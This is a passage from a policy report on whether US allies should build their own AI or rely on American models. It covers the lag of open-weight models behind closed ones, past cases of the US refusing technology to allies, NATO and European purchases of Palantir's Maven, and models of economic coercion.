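The public record does not yet show AI-assisted research widening the lead of closed models over open ones. Raschka's figures for the lag of major open-weight releases are 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026, with Ergo an exception at 175. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. But these comparisons cover only released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a lead from AI-assisted research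 would appear in those first. A steady lag can also hide a growing difference in ability, because a model three months behind is missing more if progress has sped up.

The second-mover argument is therefore strong for ordinary government work, where a model from six months ago is usually good enough. It is weaker for cyber defence, where the lag is longer and an attacker may have the newer model. But most allies could not close that gap by building their own models, because their developers are even further behind than the open models.

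### Deciding what would end the wait

Lu and colleagues recommend setting triggers in advance for ending the wait, such as a widening gap in ability, a change in a supplier's prices or policies, or clear progress in domestic skills. They don't give numbers, but a government could set its own. It might decide to fund a training run if the best open-weight model it is willing to use falls more than a year behind, if developers stop licensing new weights for public services, or if the cost of the model it needs drops below €1 billion.

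A second export order against allies would raise p and justify a larger fallback, but would not by itself make a domestic model any better or cheaper. If a domestic pilot loses a blind test against a retrained foreign model, the government could keep its engineers and drop the plan for a bigger model. Because the lag can change by a month between releases, a review every six months would be more useful than a five-year strategy. The government would also need to train engineers and arrange electricity before it decides to build, or the decision would be followed by several more years of waiting.

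## What happened when allies were refused technology before

The United States has refused technology to allies before. Another AI cutoff would be less alarming if refusal speeds up an ally's own development and if cooperation resumes once the ally has something to offer. Four cases, involving nuclear weapons, missiles, computers and satellite navigation, partly support both claims, but the allies' alternatives took years and one failed commercially.

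### Britain's atomic bomb

In 1941 British leaders thought their atomic bomb research was ahead of America's, and they showed no enthusiasm when President Franklin Roosevelt proposed a joint project. A year later Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers to build even a pilot plant, and the minister in charge called its research "a dwindling asset", according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*.

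Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. By then the United States was carrying most of the burden. The agreement promised full exchange of scientific research, but information about designing and operating large plants would be shared case by case. In 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that full collaboration, both military and commercial, should continue after the war. Brown writes that Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about this second agreement.

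After the war Britain asked for help building a reactor to make plutonium. President Harry Truman had signed a memorandum in November 1945 calling for "full and effective cooperation", but he now said it covered only basic science, according to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear information with any other country, with death as the maximum penalty.

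Britain had begun work on its own bomb before the refusal. The British Academy's *Chronology* shows that ministers approved the plutonium reactor in December 1945, eight months before the Act. They approved the weapon itself in January 1947, at a meeting that did not include the ministers responsible for finance and trade, who had argued that the country could not afford a £30–40 million enrichment plant. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had replied to them, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." Prestige was one motive. Another was security, because NATO did not yet exist and Britain could not be sure that American bombs would protect it, as the government history *What's the Context?* (2022) explains.

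Britain tested its first bomb on 3 October 1952, a little over six years after the McMahon Act. According to Hansard (1952), the official record of Parliament, Churchill put the cost at well over £100 million and said he did not doubt that the test would lead to much closer exchange with the Americans. Five days after that statement, on 28 October, he told MPs that the McMahon Act still prevented full cooperation (Hansard, 1952). Britain fell behind again on 1 November, when the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb.

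Britain also had uranium to offer before it had a bomb. Under a 1946 arrangement it received half of the newly available ore, more than it could use, while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 the two governments agreed on new terms that gave the United States most of the ore and Britain information in nine areas. Arneson admits that the Americans then shared less than Britain wanted. By then they had the uranium. In 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme, was exposed as a Soviet spy, which ended any small chance of a joint programme.

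Full cooperation returned only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Three weeks later, President Dwight Eisenhower agreed to seek a change in the law. Britain had tested a thermonuclear device that May but did not explode its first megaton bomb until two weeks after Eisenhower's promise, so fear of Soviet missiles probably mattered at least as much as British progress.

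Britain's progress on nuclear weapons affected what it could receive. The 1958 amendment allows the exchange of weapons information needed to improve an ally's designs only if the ally "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", according to the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*. The preamble to the Mutual Defence Agreement, signed the next day, says both countries had done so (UK Government's *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes*, 1958). Vance's *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower* (1958) reports that when experts first met that August, some of the British information "generally paralleled" the American. Allies without a bomb, such as Canada and West Germany, got narrower agreements.

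Qualifying for this exchange was expensive. Parliament authorised about £340 million for atomic energy over the five years to March 1958, not counting some secret sums (Hansard (1957)). The agreement is still in force, and in 2024 the two governments removed its remaining expiry date. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*, it has greatly reduced the cost of Britain's deterrent.

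### Skybolt and Polaris

Britain also needed a way to deliver its warheads. In March 1960 Eisenhower assured Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, that the United States would develop Skybolt, a bomber-launched missile. In return, Macmillan secretly offered a submarine base at Holy Loch in Scotland, according to Brookings' *Skybolt Air-Launched Ballistic Missile (AGM-48A)*. A month later Britain cancelled its own rocket, Blue Streak.

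President Kennedy's administration cancelled the Skybolt missile in December 1962, after poor tests and rising costs. Macmillan's government suspected the real aim was to end Britain's independent deterrent, while the Americans said their reasons were purely technical and financial (*The Skybolt Missile Cancellation*, 1995). The American explanation is plausible, since the US Air Force lost the missile too. Kennedy also offered to split the remaining development costs with Britain or to provide another missile, Hound Dog (*Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, American Presidency Project).

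Macmillan declined both offers and asked for Polaris, a better, submarine-launched missile. The United States agreed ten days after the cancellation, although the State Department feared setting an example for other allies. Britain would build the submarines and warheads and assign them to NATO, but could use them alone when "supreme national interests" were at stake. The submarines took over as Britain's main deterrent in June 1969, six and a half years after the deal. The official estimate in Hansard (1968) was £350 million to build the force and about £22.5 million a year to run it.

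After losing Skybolt, Britain turned to another American missile, Polaris, rather than developing its own, because it had given up its own missile option when it accepted Skybolt. Macmillan asked for a study of a domestic alternative in case the Polaris deal collapsed, but his defence minister said that Britain could not afford to develop one from scratch and ended the study within weeks. Britain had kept the skills to make warheads and submarines, so it had to ask for only part of the system.

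Polaris then needed a British upgrade, Chevaline, to get past the missile defences around Moscow. The British Academy's chronology gives Chevaline's estimated cost as about £170 million in 1974 and £810 million in 1977, and inflation explains only part of the increase.

### France's computers

France was building a nuclear force that it would not commit to NATO. In April 1964 the US government adopted a policy of refusing to sell equipment that would directly help such a force. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* explains this policy. The United States had promised France nothing comparable to its wartime agreements with Britain. US officials denied export licences for the large American computers that French weapons scientists wanted.

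In 1966 France launched the Plan Calcul, a state programme to create a domestic computer industry. It did so partly because an ally had refused it technology, and partly because the American company General Electric had bought into Bull, France's largest computer maker, and the merged business had dropped two of Bull's computers (*Plan Calcul*).

The plan's main company, CII, had some success with a machine launched in 1971, but it never became a lasting rival to the American firms. It joined Unidata, a European venture with Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands. The French firm CGE, a CII shareholder, objected to the dominance of its rival Siemens. Unidata broke up in the mid-1970s. Honeywell-Bull, which was partly American-owned, absorbed CII, so after about a decade of state support France's national computer champion was again tied to an American company.

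The weapons programme did better. The US refusal may have slowed it, but France still tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968. The Plan Calcul probably contributed little to that, because CII was less than two years old at the time.

The United States began secretly helping the French nuclear programme in 1969. It asked for no direct payment, and Henry Kissinger later described the return as "the basic orientation of French policy", according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*. France had just tested its hydrogen bomb, which fits the claim that a new capability brings cooperation back. But both countries also had new presidents in 1969, and Kissinger's explanation was about politics rather than French technology.

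By 1975 the American company Control Data wanted to sell one of its largest computers to the French weapons division. According to a U.S. State Department memorandum, IBM objected strongly because officials had consistently told it that such sales were forbidden. The old refusal was now causing trouble between American companies as well as between governments.

### Galileo

The US government owns the Global Positioning System (GPS) and offered its civilian signals to users everywhere. European governments never lost the service the way Britain lost nuclear information, but the American military controlled it and could deny the signals in a conflict. In 1998 the European Union decided to develop its own system, Galileo.

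The United States opposed Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. AFP's *US Warns EU About Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) reported that Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers in December 2001 about the risks to future NATO operations. One dispute was over Europe's plan to put a Galileo signal on the same frequencies as an American military one, which would have prevented the United States from jamming Galileo without jamming its own forces. A hostile American commentary in The Space Review called this a sort of veto over US security policy.

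CSIS (2004), a Washington think tank, describes how strong American opposition to Galileo gave way, over four years of difficult talks, to an unexpected degree of compatibility with GPS. *Agreement on Galileo seen as enhancing GPS* (AIN, 2007) reports that under the June 2004 agreement, each side owns and runs its own system, the two systems work together, and neither side requires aircraft in its airspace to use its own. Europe had not yet launched a Galileo satellite, so a credible plan and the trouble it could cause were enough to get a deal.

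The system itself took much longer. Europe meant to finish it by 2008, but the first services opened only in December 2016. Work stopped for half of 2005 while member states and private investors argued. Joint AI projects run the same risk. Open Europe, a campaign group critical of the project, estimated that the cost to taxpayers had risen from €2.6 billion to €20 billion or more, including 20 years of operation. Europe got a service that still works if GPS fails, and ordinary receivers can use both.

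### How well the two claims hold up

The British bomb is the best evidence that refusal speeds up development, but refusal also slowed the work in one way. The McMahon Act made ministers more willing to pay for a bomb, but it deprived engineers of American designs that would have saved them time. Clement Attlee, the prime minister, asked Truman for the information to save that time. With American help, Britain would probably have had a bomb before 1952.

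The McMahon Act also cut off Canada, which had taken part in the wartime atomic project, but Canada never built a bomb. A list of only the refused allies that built their own technology leaves out countries like Canada, so it overstates how often refusal has that effect. France's computer industry shows that even an ally that tries to build its own may end up without a competitive product.

The claim that cooperation resumes has more support, although the delays varied greatly. Britain waited 12 years for full nuclear cooperation and ten days for Polaris. The ally also needed to have something that mattered to Washington at the time. Britain's uranium helped it get a limited deal in 1948, but its bomb gained it little at first in 1952, and France gained nothing visible from CII's computers. In the nuclear cases, a change in the Soviet threat or in political leadership helped cooperation resume.

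### How AI differs

A missile or computer keeps working after delivery, whereas API access can end within hours, as it did in June 2026. The difference is smaller for complex weapons, which can need servicing by the supplier. Chatham House's *The UK's nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) reports that Britain's Trident missiles, which replaced Polaris, have to return to the United States every few years for maintenance by their manufacturer. Britain would therefore have years rather than hours to respond to a cutoff. Downloaded model weights are safer than a missile in that they need no servicing by the supplier, though they go out of date. GPS is the closest match for an API because its users depend on a signal that the owner must keep sending.

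AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. Polaris took six and a half years to enter service fully, about the time between GPT-3 in 2020 and the models of late 2026. Britain's first bomb remained useful after the Americans had a hydrogen bomb, because it could still destroy a city, but a cyber defence model that arrived six years late would be nearly worthless. For fixed tasks such as translation, falling costs help a refused ally. It can also download open-weight models, whereas nobody offered Britain a free bomb design in 1946.

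AI also differs from nuclear technology in who owns it. The US government controlled its nuclear secrets, so it could share them once Congress and the president agreed. The leading AI models belong to private companies, which want foreign customers and can press the government to let them sell abroad, as Control Data did in the 1970s. But these companies can also refuse a customer that the government would accept.

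The skills that people bring home from working abroad are a closer parallel. Nineteen British scientists worked at Los Alamos, the American atomic bomb laboratory, during the war, and Britain drew on such experience after 1946. A French or Korean AI developer could likewise draw on the experience of engineers from its own country who have worked at American AI companies, if it can afford to hire them and get enough chips.

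The McMahon Act was a statute, so British prime ministers who persuaded a president still had to wait for Congress. The June 2026 restriction was a letter from one department, which withdrew it after 18 days. No ally had built or offered anything new by then. A cutoff that short would end before an ally had hired staff for a new training programme, so only what the ally had ready before the cutoff could help.

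## How armed forces choose between allied and domestic AI

Military buyers care more than civilian ones about who could interrupt an AI system. A tax office that loses an imported model for 18 days can catch up afterwards, but an army at war may not be able to. Several US allies have bought American systems anyway, because those systems already work and because they expect to fight alongside American forces.

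### What armies need that ministries do not

Much military data is secret, so an army cannot send it to a model on a foreign supplier's ordinary computers. Secrecy also limits who may work on the system, because an engineer who repairs a database can often read what is in it.

Military systems also have to work without an internet connection, because submarines and front-line units often lose contact with headquarters and an enemy will try to jam their communications. A model on a drone has to run on the hardware the drone carries, so the newest and largest models may be useless there even if the army has permission to use them.

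A government may also want to use force when the state that supplies its AI objects. This was mainly a French concern until early 2026, when President Trump threatened to annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. Danish planners could not safely assume that American systems would keep working in a dispute over Greenland.

The need to work with allied forces is a reason to choose allied AI over domestic AI. If a Polish radar detects a missile heading for Lithuania, Lithuanian and American commanders need to see it within seconds. Armed forces call this interoperability, the ability of different forces' systems to exchange information and use it. The simplest way to get it is for allies to buy the same software.

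### Where a foreign supplier could stop a targeting system

Most of the recent decisions in Europe concern the Maven Smart System, made by the American data company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, radar tracks, drone video and reports from troops on one map. It then marks likely targets and suggests which units could respond, and officers decide what to do. With it, 20 to 50 soldiers can process information that once required hundreds or thousands of analysts, according to bin.ua's *НАТО приймає на озброєння систему штучного інтелекту Palantir*, citing the Financial Times.

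A system like this has several parts, and a foreign company or government could interfere with each of them in a different way.

| Part | How a foreigner could stop or limit it | The buyer's best protection |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming data, such as satellite images | Stop sending them | Its own satellites, or several suppliers |
| Data platform, which combines the data | Refuse to renew the licence, or disable the software remotely | A closed network, and data that other software can read |
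| Model, which recognises objects and summarises reports | End API access, or forbid some uses | Weights on its own hardware |
| Cloud | Suspend the service, or demand data through the courts | Its own servers |
| Updates | Withhold them | The source code, and engineers who can change it |
| Support staff | Call them home | Trained staff of its own |

In October 2026 Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British and European business, said of Maven that "there are no kill switches" and that neither the company nor the US government could turn it off remotely (The Vanguard USA, *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch*, 2026). That is plausible for software on a closed military network. But as with the French-run clouds, the US government could still block updates, and Maven's models might then fail to recognise a new type of Russian vehicle.

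Communications are another weak point. The same month, Ukraine's connection to Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, slowed, and Elon Musk later said that SpaceX had throttled it. During the disruption, he wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield, the military version, and that the military and ultimately the president decide on any limits. Trump replied that it "wasn't me". A headquarters that gets its drone video through such a link could have a working copy of Maven but little video to view on it.

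### The American intelligence pause of March 2025

The United States has already cut off Ukraine's incoming data once. Trump suspended military aid to Ukraine on 3 March 2025, after a public quarrel with President Volodymyr Zelensky at the White House. Two days later, CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that intelligence sharing had stopped too. Intelligence sharing resumed on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

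The US government never published a list of what it had withheld. Press reports agreed that Ukraine lost data for aiming long-range weapons at targets in Russia, but differed on whether warnings of Russian missile attacks continued. The best-documented loss was access to satellite images. The American company Maxar confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts in its programme for sharing commercial images with partners.

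The effect on the fighting is harder to establish. During the same days, Russian troops recaptured most of the territory that Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region, including the town of Sudzha, and some Ukrainian soldiers blamed the pause. But Russian drones had been attacking the Ukrainians' main supply road for weeks, and the assault would probably have made progress anyway. France said it was still sharing intelligence, though it has far fewer satellites than the United States.

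Ukraine has no defence treaty with the United States, so a NATO member might fare better. Still, by pausing intelligence sharing, Washington showed that it was willing to use intelligence as leverage over a country at war and could do so without interfering with any software in Kyiv.

### NATO, Britain and Poland buy Palantir

NATO ordered Maven for its main military headquarters in Belgium on 25 March 2025, two weeks after the pause ended. The table compares that purchase with four national decisions.

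| Buyer | Supplier | Price and length | Published safeguards | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | Palantir | Undisclosed | Runs on NATO's own secret network | In use |
| Britain | Palantir | £240.6 million, 2026–2029 | Data stay in Britain; no shutdown without the ministry's consent | In use |
| Poland | Palantir | About $300 million over five years | Polish servers and keys; no remote access | Signed on 27 November |
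| Germany | Undecided | None yet | No company staff may see national data | Prototype due in 2027 |
| France | Mistral, for models | Undisclosed, three years | French infrastructure | In force |

NATO bought Palantir's Maven system in only six months and did not invite competing offers, according to the Bulgarian article *Американският изкуствен интелект, който преобразява НАТО в по-опасна военна машина*. Euronews reported a price of €480 million, but neither side has confirmed it, and the figure may be a mix-up with a $480 million contract that the US Army signed for Maven in 2024. NATO declared "full technical" readiness in June 2026, which means that commanders may use Maven for operations on the secret network, although some data sources may not work yet and some staff may not be trained. NATO left Palantir's name out of the announcement. Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira* cites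 The Times' view that this was deliberate, because France and Germany dislike depending on the company.

Britain has used Palantir's software for about a decade. *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*, a government press release of September 2025, announced up to £1.5 billion of Palantir investment in Britain. It also identified military work worth up to £750 million over five years, including tools that speed up targeting. In December the Ministry of Defence signed a new licence and support agreement with Palantir without a competition.

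The Ministry of Defence's reasons, set out in *UK5* (2025), amount to an admission of lock-in. Only Palantir can license the software the ministry uses for data analysis. A new supplier would have to rebuild it and get new security approval, and staff would need retraining. The ministry also expected a switch to disrupt current operations and weaken its links with allies' Palantir systems. The previous agreement was worth £75 million, according to ITPro's *MoD targets ‘integrated’ data-driven armed forces with £75m Palantir deal*. The new one costs about three times as much over the same period, though some of the increase may pay for wider use.

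Luke Pollard, then a defence minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that the data stay in Britain under the ministry's control, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026). When an MP asked for the exit strategy, he said the ministry keeps all contracts under review and wants more British suppliers. In a written answer the next day, also on Parallel Parliament, he added that Palantir cannot shut the system down without the ministry's agreement.

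That promise binds Palantir but not the US government. If an American order forbade the company to support the software, as the June 2026 order forbade Anthropic to serve foreigners, Britain might have a good claim in court, but its system could still slowly get worse. Outsiders also cannot check the promise's wording. By law the ministry should have published the contract within 90 days, but *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished on 12 November. An official blamed an "admin error".

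The total cost is unclear too. The ministry paid Palantir £282 million in the decade to March 2026, but its published contracts add up to only £95.9 million, according to a Financial Times investigation reported in Delo.ua's *Минобороны Британии тайно заплатило компании Palantir на $240 млн больше официальных отчетов*. At least one secret contract explains part of the gap.

In June 2026 a committee of MPs called Palantir's growing presence in the public sector an "unacceptable point of weakness", according to LBC's *What is Palantir and why is it controversial?* (2026). Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that summer, had avoided the company as mayor of Greater Manchester. But Il Foglio's *Burnham wants digital sovereignty in London, but is courting Palantir* (2026) notes that his choice for defence secretary, Wes Streeting, had defended Palantir's health service contract.

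The UK government has taken a small step to reduce lock-in. In December it gave the British company Arondite £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces change AI models without replacing the systems underneath, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). This would help if a model supplier withdrew, but it would help less if Palantir withdrew, because the Ministry of Defence would still have to rebuild its data platform.

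Poland's safeguards look stronger because they are technical as well as contractual. Polish forces will run Maven on a closed military network and hold all the encryption keys, and Palantir will have no remote access, according to Defence24's *Poland turns to Palantir*. The defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, called Maven the most mature and proven product and said he would have chosen a Polish one if it had comparable abilities. His ministry is developing two systems, AIRON and NEFRYT, which he thinks could replace Palantir's tools, possibly before the five years end.

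Polish critics are not satisfied. Fakti.bg's *Poland signs $300 million deal with Palantir* reports that the country's ombudsman asked the ministry about data protection and automated processing. A closed network also doesn't guarantee updates. But Poland borders Russia and Belarus, so a good system now is probably worth more to it than a fully independent one in 2029, provided the ministry actually funds the Polish replacements.

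### Germany and France keep their national data away from it

Germany uses NATO's Maven system but has refused to use Palantir's software on its own data. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the German cyber force, explained in April 2026 that Palantir employees operate Maven at NATO. He found it unthinkable to give industry staff access to Germany's national data, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundeswehr setzt nicht auf Palantir-Software*. Palantir replied that customers can install and use its software without Palantir employees present, dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bundeswehr will Palantir vorläufig nicht einsetzen* reported.

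The Polish contract will test that reply. If Polish soldiers can run Maven without the company's staff, Daum's stated objection will be much weaker, and Germany's remaining worry will be the more general one about depending on an American supplier.

Germany's armed forces do not yet seem to have chosen the French company ChapsVision, despite reports that Germany has. In April they shortlisted ChapsVision and two German firms, Almato and Orcrist, for a military cloud. By September they were reviewing 30 offers for battlefield software, with a prototype due in the second quarter of 2027 and a full alternative to Palantir in mid-2028, according to *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (2026). The cloud and the battlefield software may be separate projects. Either way, German commanders will get much of their picture of the eastern front from NATO's Maven for about two more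 years.

Germany's procurement office has also obtained the source code of an operating system for military missions from the German company Helsing, according to hartpunkt's *Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus* (2026). With the code, the office could in principle hire another company to maintain the software if Helsing failed or changed owners. None of the published Palantir terms includes this safeguard.

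The French armed forces signed a framework agreement with Mistral on 16 December 2025. It covers the whole armed forces ministry and some public bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission. Mistral will adapt its models to military data and run them on French infrastructure, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* (2026). The ministry said France had to keep its technological lead. It did not disclose the agreement's value, according to The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI*, which lists transcription, translation and document analysis among the likely uses.

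Mistral's models cannot replace Maven, because Maven is mainly a data platform. France has its own data platforms, such as Artemis, though experts quoted in the Financial Times in 2025 described such tools as alternatives rather than direct competitors. For office work, the French armed forces ministry built a platform called GenIAl on open-weight models, which the ministry replaces regularly. GenIAl had more than 100,000 users by the end of 2025.

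France hardened its policy after the Anthropic cutoff. On 19 June 2026, a week after the American order, it declared defence AI an essential security interest, according to the ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Under EU law, such interests can justify buying outside the normal competition rules. The French procurement agency is also rewriting contract clauses to force suppliers to accept other companies' AI in their systems, as La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports.

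Neutral Switzerland reached a similar view to Germany's. An internal army report from December 2024, which the magazine Republik made public a year later, advised looking for alternatives to Palantir. It found that the army could not rule out American access to its data and would depend on Palantir's specialists. Palantir disputes the point about data access. A British MP later told the Commons that the Swiss army had "rejected" Palantir on security grounds, which slightly overstates what is known about the report.

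Some existing customers are having doubts. The Dutch army wants a European alternative by 2028, according to CaleaEuropeana.ro's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026). According to VietNamNet's *Ba Lan đặt cược vào công nghệ AI chiến trường của Mỹ*, El País reported that Spain will let a military intelligence contract with Palantir expire at the end of 2026, and the Danish outlet Altinget reported that Denmark's forces have orders to stop talks about Maven. Neither government appears to have confirmed these reports.

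Palantir's European rivals are small. TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* lists Helsing's Clarity, Thales's HexaForce and the French start-up Comand AI. The Swedish manufacturer Saab agreed to buy 10 percent of Comand AI for €11.1 million, which values the start-up at about €111 million. Palantir was worth $375 billion in June 2026.

Allies outside Europe have disclosed less. In 2024 Australia hired Amazon to build a top-secret cloud for its intelligence agencies and armed forces, for at least A$2 billion over ten years. The data centres will be in Australia, but a subsidiary of the American company will build and run them. Comparable decisions in Japan, South Korea and Canada are much less well documented.

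### When the company sets the limits

A supplier's rules can restrict how an army uses AI even when both governments approve of the use. The clearest example is the dispute that led the US government to blacklist Anthropic before the June order. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir since 2024. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

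Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough to control autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The Pentagon answered that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how armed forces act within the law. When Anthropic held out, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally applies to firms with ties to hostile states, and Anthropic sued.

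A manufacturer that knows its product will fail at a task should be able to refuse to sell it for that task, but an army can't base its plans on a supplier that might object halfway through a war. An ally would have less leverage in such a dispute than the Pentagon did, because it buys less and cannot threaten an American company with American law. A contractor might also remove the disputed model from a product the ally uses.

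Licences can restrict open-weight models too. Meta barred military use of its free Llama models until November 2024, when it made an exception for US agencies and some close allies. It extended the exception to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea about ten months later, in September 2025. Meta could not have switched off copies running on those countries' own servers, but a defence ministry is unlikely to build a weapon on software it has no right to use.

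A domestic supplier can also object to military uses of its AI, and its staff may protest. But its own government can change the laws that bind it, or negotiate with it without involving another country.

### One shared system or many national ones

Those who favour a common system argue that separate ones would slow the alliance down. If each of NATO's 32 members connected its own software directly to every other member's, they would need 496 links (32 × 31 ÷ 2). Each link would have to translate both the format and the meaning of the data. One army might record a missile launcher as "confirmed" after a single drone has seen it, while another requires two sources. A commander who assumes that both armies use the same standard could attack the wrong target. Small allies would also spend scarce money rebuilding software that Palantir already sells.

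Opponents argue that relying on one supplier gives the alliance a single point of failure. Mosley told The Times that if NATO goes to war, it will do so with Palantir's software. A serious flaw in the software, a successful Russian intrusion or a dispute with Washington could then affect NATO's headquarters and many national forces at once. The company could also raise prices, knowing from the British notice how much it would cost a customer to leave.

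If every system followed one common standard, NATO's 32 members would need only 32 connections, which weakens the objection that a mixture of systems requires too many links. NATO's version of Maven is modular so that it can accept other software and data, and Germany already uses its findings while keeping national data elsewhere. But a common standard has to define what the data means as well as its file format, and there is no public evidence that a mixture of systems would keep up in a fast, large war.

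NATO has a good case for using one system at its own headquarters, where 32 countries have to look at the same map. The case for every member also buying that system for its national forces is weaker, because the alliance would fall back on those forces if the shared system failed. But national systems are worth their cost only if they can exchange data with NATO's. A German platform that could not send a target to a Polish battery would make both countries less safe. In 2027, when Germany's prototype is due and Poland should have its own copy of Maven running, German officers can start checking whether the two systems can exchange data.

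## What allies can bargain with

Germany and Poland can decide whose battlefield software to buy, but they can't make Washington keep sending satellite images or new models. They can offer or refuse things the United States needs. American AI companies rely on Dutch machines, German mirrors, Korean memory and Japanese chemicals. These supplies give allies some bargaining power, though less than it might seem from this list.

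### How states exploit central positions

International networks tend to become centralised. Banks, for example, join whichever payment-messaging system most other banks already use, so one system ends up carrying most of the traffic. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) call such a central point a hub and argue that a state with power over a hub can use it against others. The state can read what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

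One of the two main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system behind international bank transfers. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly to avoid depending on a rival system from the bank that became Citibank. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank that lost access had no good substitute.

To exploit a hub, a state also needs legal authority over it and domestic institutions that can give the order. SWIFT is based in Belgium but kept a copy of its data in Virginia. In Krugman's *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence* (2026), Farrell recalls that SWIFT still fended off most American requests for data until the attacks of 11 September 2001, because the US Treasury was protecting it. The Treasury began supporting the requests after the attacks.

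The theory fits frontier AI well. Most of the strongest models run on computers that a few American companies control, so prompts from foreign ministries and firms pass through places that American courts can reach. The June order clearly showed the chokepoint effect. In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought that the US government could watch internet traffic but lacked the domestic institutions to cut other states off. For AI models, the government found such an institution in the Commerce Department, which can send a company a private licensing letter, though no court has ruled whether this power covers API access. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* compares American control of these models to China's control of magnets and Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz.

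Farrell and Newman note that their argument does not apply to goods that many suppliers sell without a shared network. Models for translating letters or summarising files are already close to being such goods, because a ministry can download several capable ones. Washington therefore has the most power over the most advanced models.

### Why targets build alternatives, and how they can overdo it

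Farrell and Newman expect the targets of coercion to defend themselves or retaliate. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models what happens when they defend themselves. In the model, a dominant country, the hegemon, sells something that others need and threatens to stop selling it unless they make concessions, such as payments, trade restrictions or political favours. A target accepts any demand that leaves it better off than losing access would. The hegemon's power over a target therefore depends on how much worse off the target would be without access.

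A target can shrink that gap by building an alternative, even one it rarely uses. French AI that is worse than American AI would still leave France better off after a cutoff than having none, so it lowers the most that Washington can demand. The hegemon therefore has an interest in discouraging alternatives. In February 2026 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, signed a cable telling American diplomats to lobby against foreign data-sovereignty laws on the grounds that they raise costs and disrupt data flows, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The cable may simply have reflected the commercial interests of American companies, but it is also consistent with what the model predicts.

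Problems arise when many countries under pressure build alternatives at once, because the dominant power's system works better the more countries use it. Suppose ten allies use American AI. Each gains €10 billion a year from it if all ten stay, and €0.5 billion less for every ally that leaves. A home system would be worth €6 billion a year after its costs. If Washington makes demands that cost each ally €3 billion a year, staying is still worth €7 billion a year, so all ten stay.

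Now suppose three allies leave because they expect the demands to grow. For the other seven, staying is worth only 10 − 1.5 − 3 = €5.5 billion, so unless Washington reduces its demands, they leave too. All ten end up with €6 billion instead of €7 billion, and Washington has lost its power over them. Each ally acted sensibly, but none counted the harm its departure did to the others. (The numbers are invented. In Clayton and colleagues' own basic model, every country cuts itself off from the hegemon completely, and all of them are worse off than they would be with neither coercion nor defences against it.)

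The hegemon can prevent this by credibly limiting its own power. In the example, all ten allies would have stayed if they had believed a promise never to demand more than €3 billion. Clayton and colleagues argue that international organisations can make such limits credible, so a hegemon may gain from rules that bind only itself. Washington has so far done nearly the opposite with AI models, because its framework for releases is secret and the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the Anthropic controls.

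AI has the economies of scale that the basic economic model assumes, because a developer with customers worldwide can afford a larger training run. But in that model, an alternative built at home is useful only in the country that built it, whereas any ally can download an open-weight AI model that another has trained. The American market is also so big that the leading developers would hardly slow down if a few allies left. If every ally built its own AI, most of the loss would probably be money wasted on similar AI models.

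A little diversification can also help a lot. Clayton and colleagues measure power by how much a country spends on the hegemon's inputs and how easily it can replace them. In a simple version of the production function they use, losing inputs that make up a share s of spending multiplies costs by

(1 − s)^(−1/(ε − 1)),

where ε is higher if the inputs are easier to replace. If ε is 5, a country that buys 95 percent of its inputs from the hegemon would see its costs rise by 111 percent after a cutoff. At 85 percent they would rise by 61 percent, and at 75 percent by 41 percent. The first ten points of diversification help far more than the next ten.

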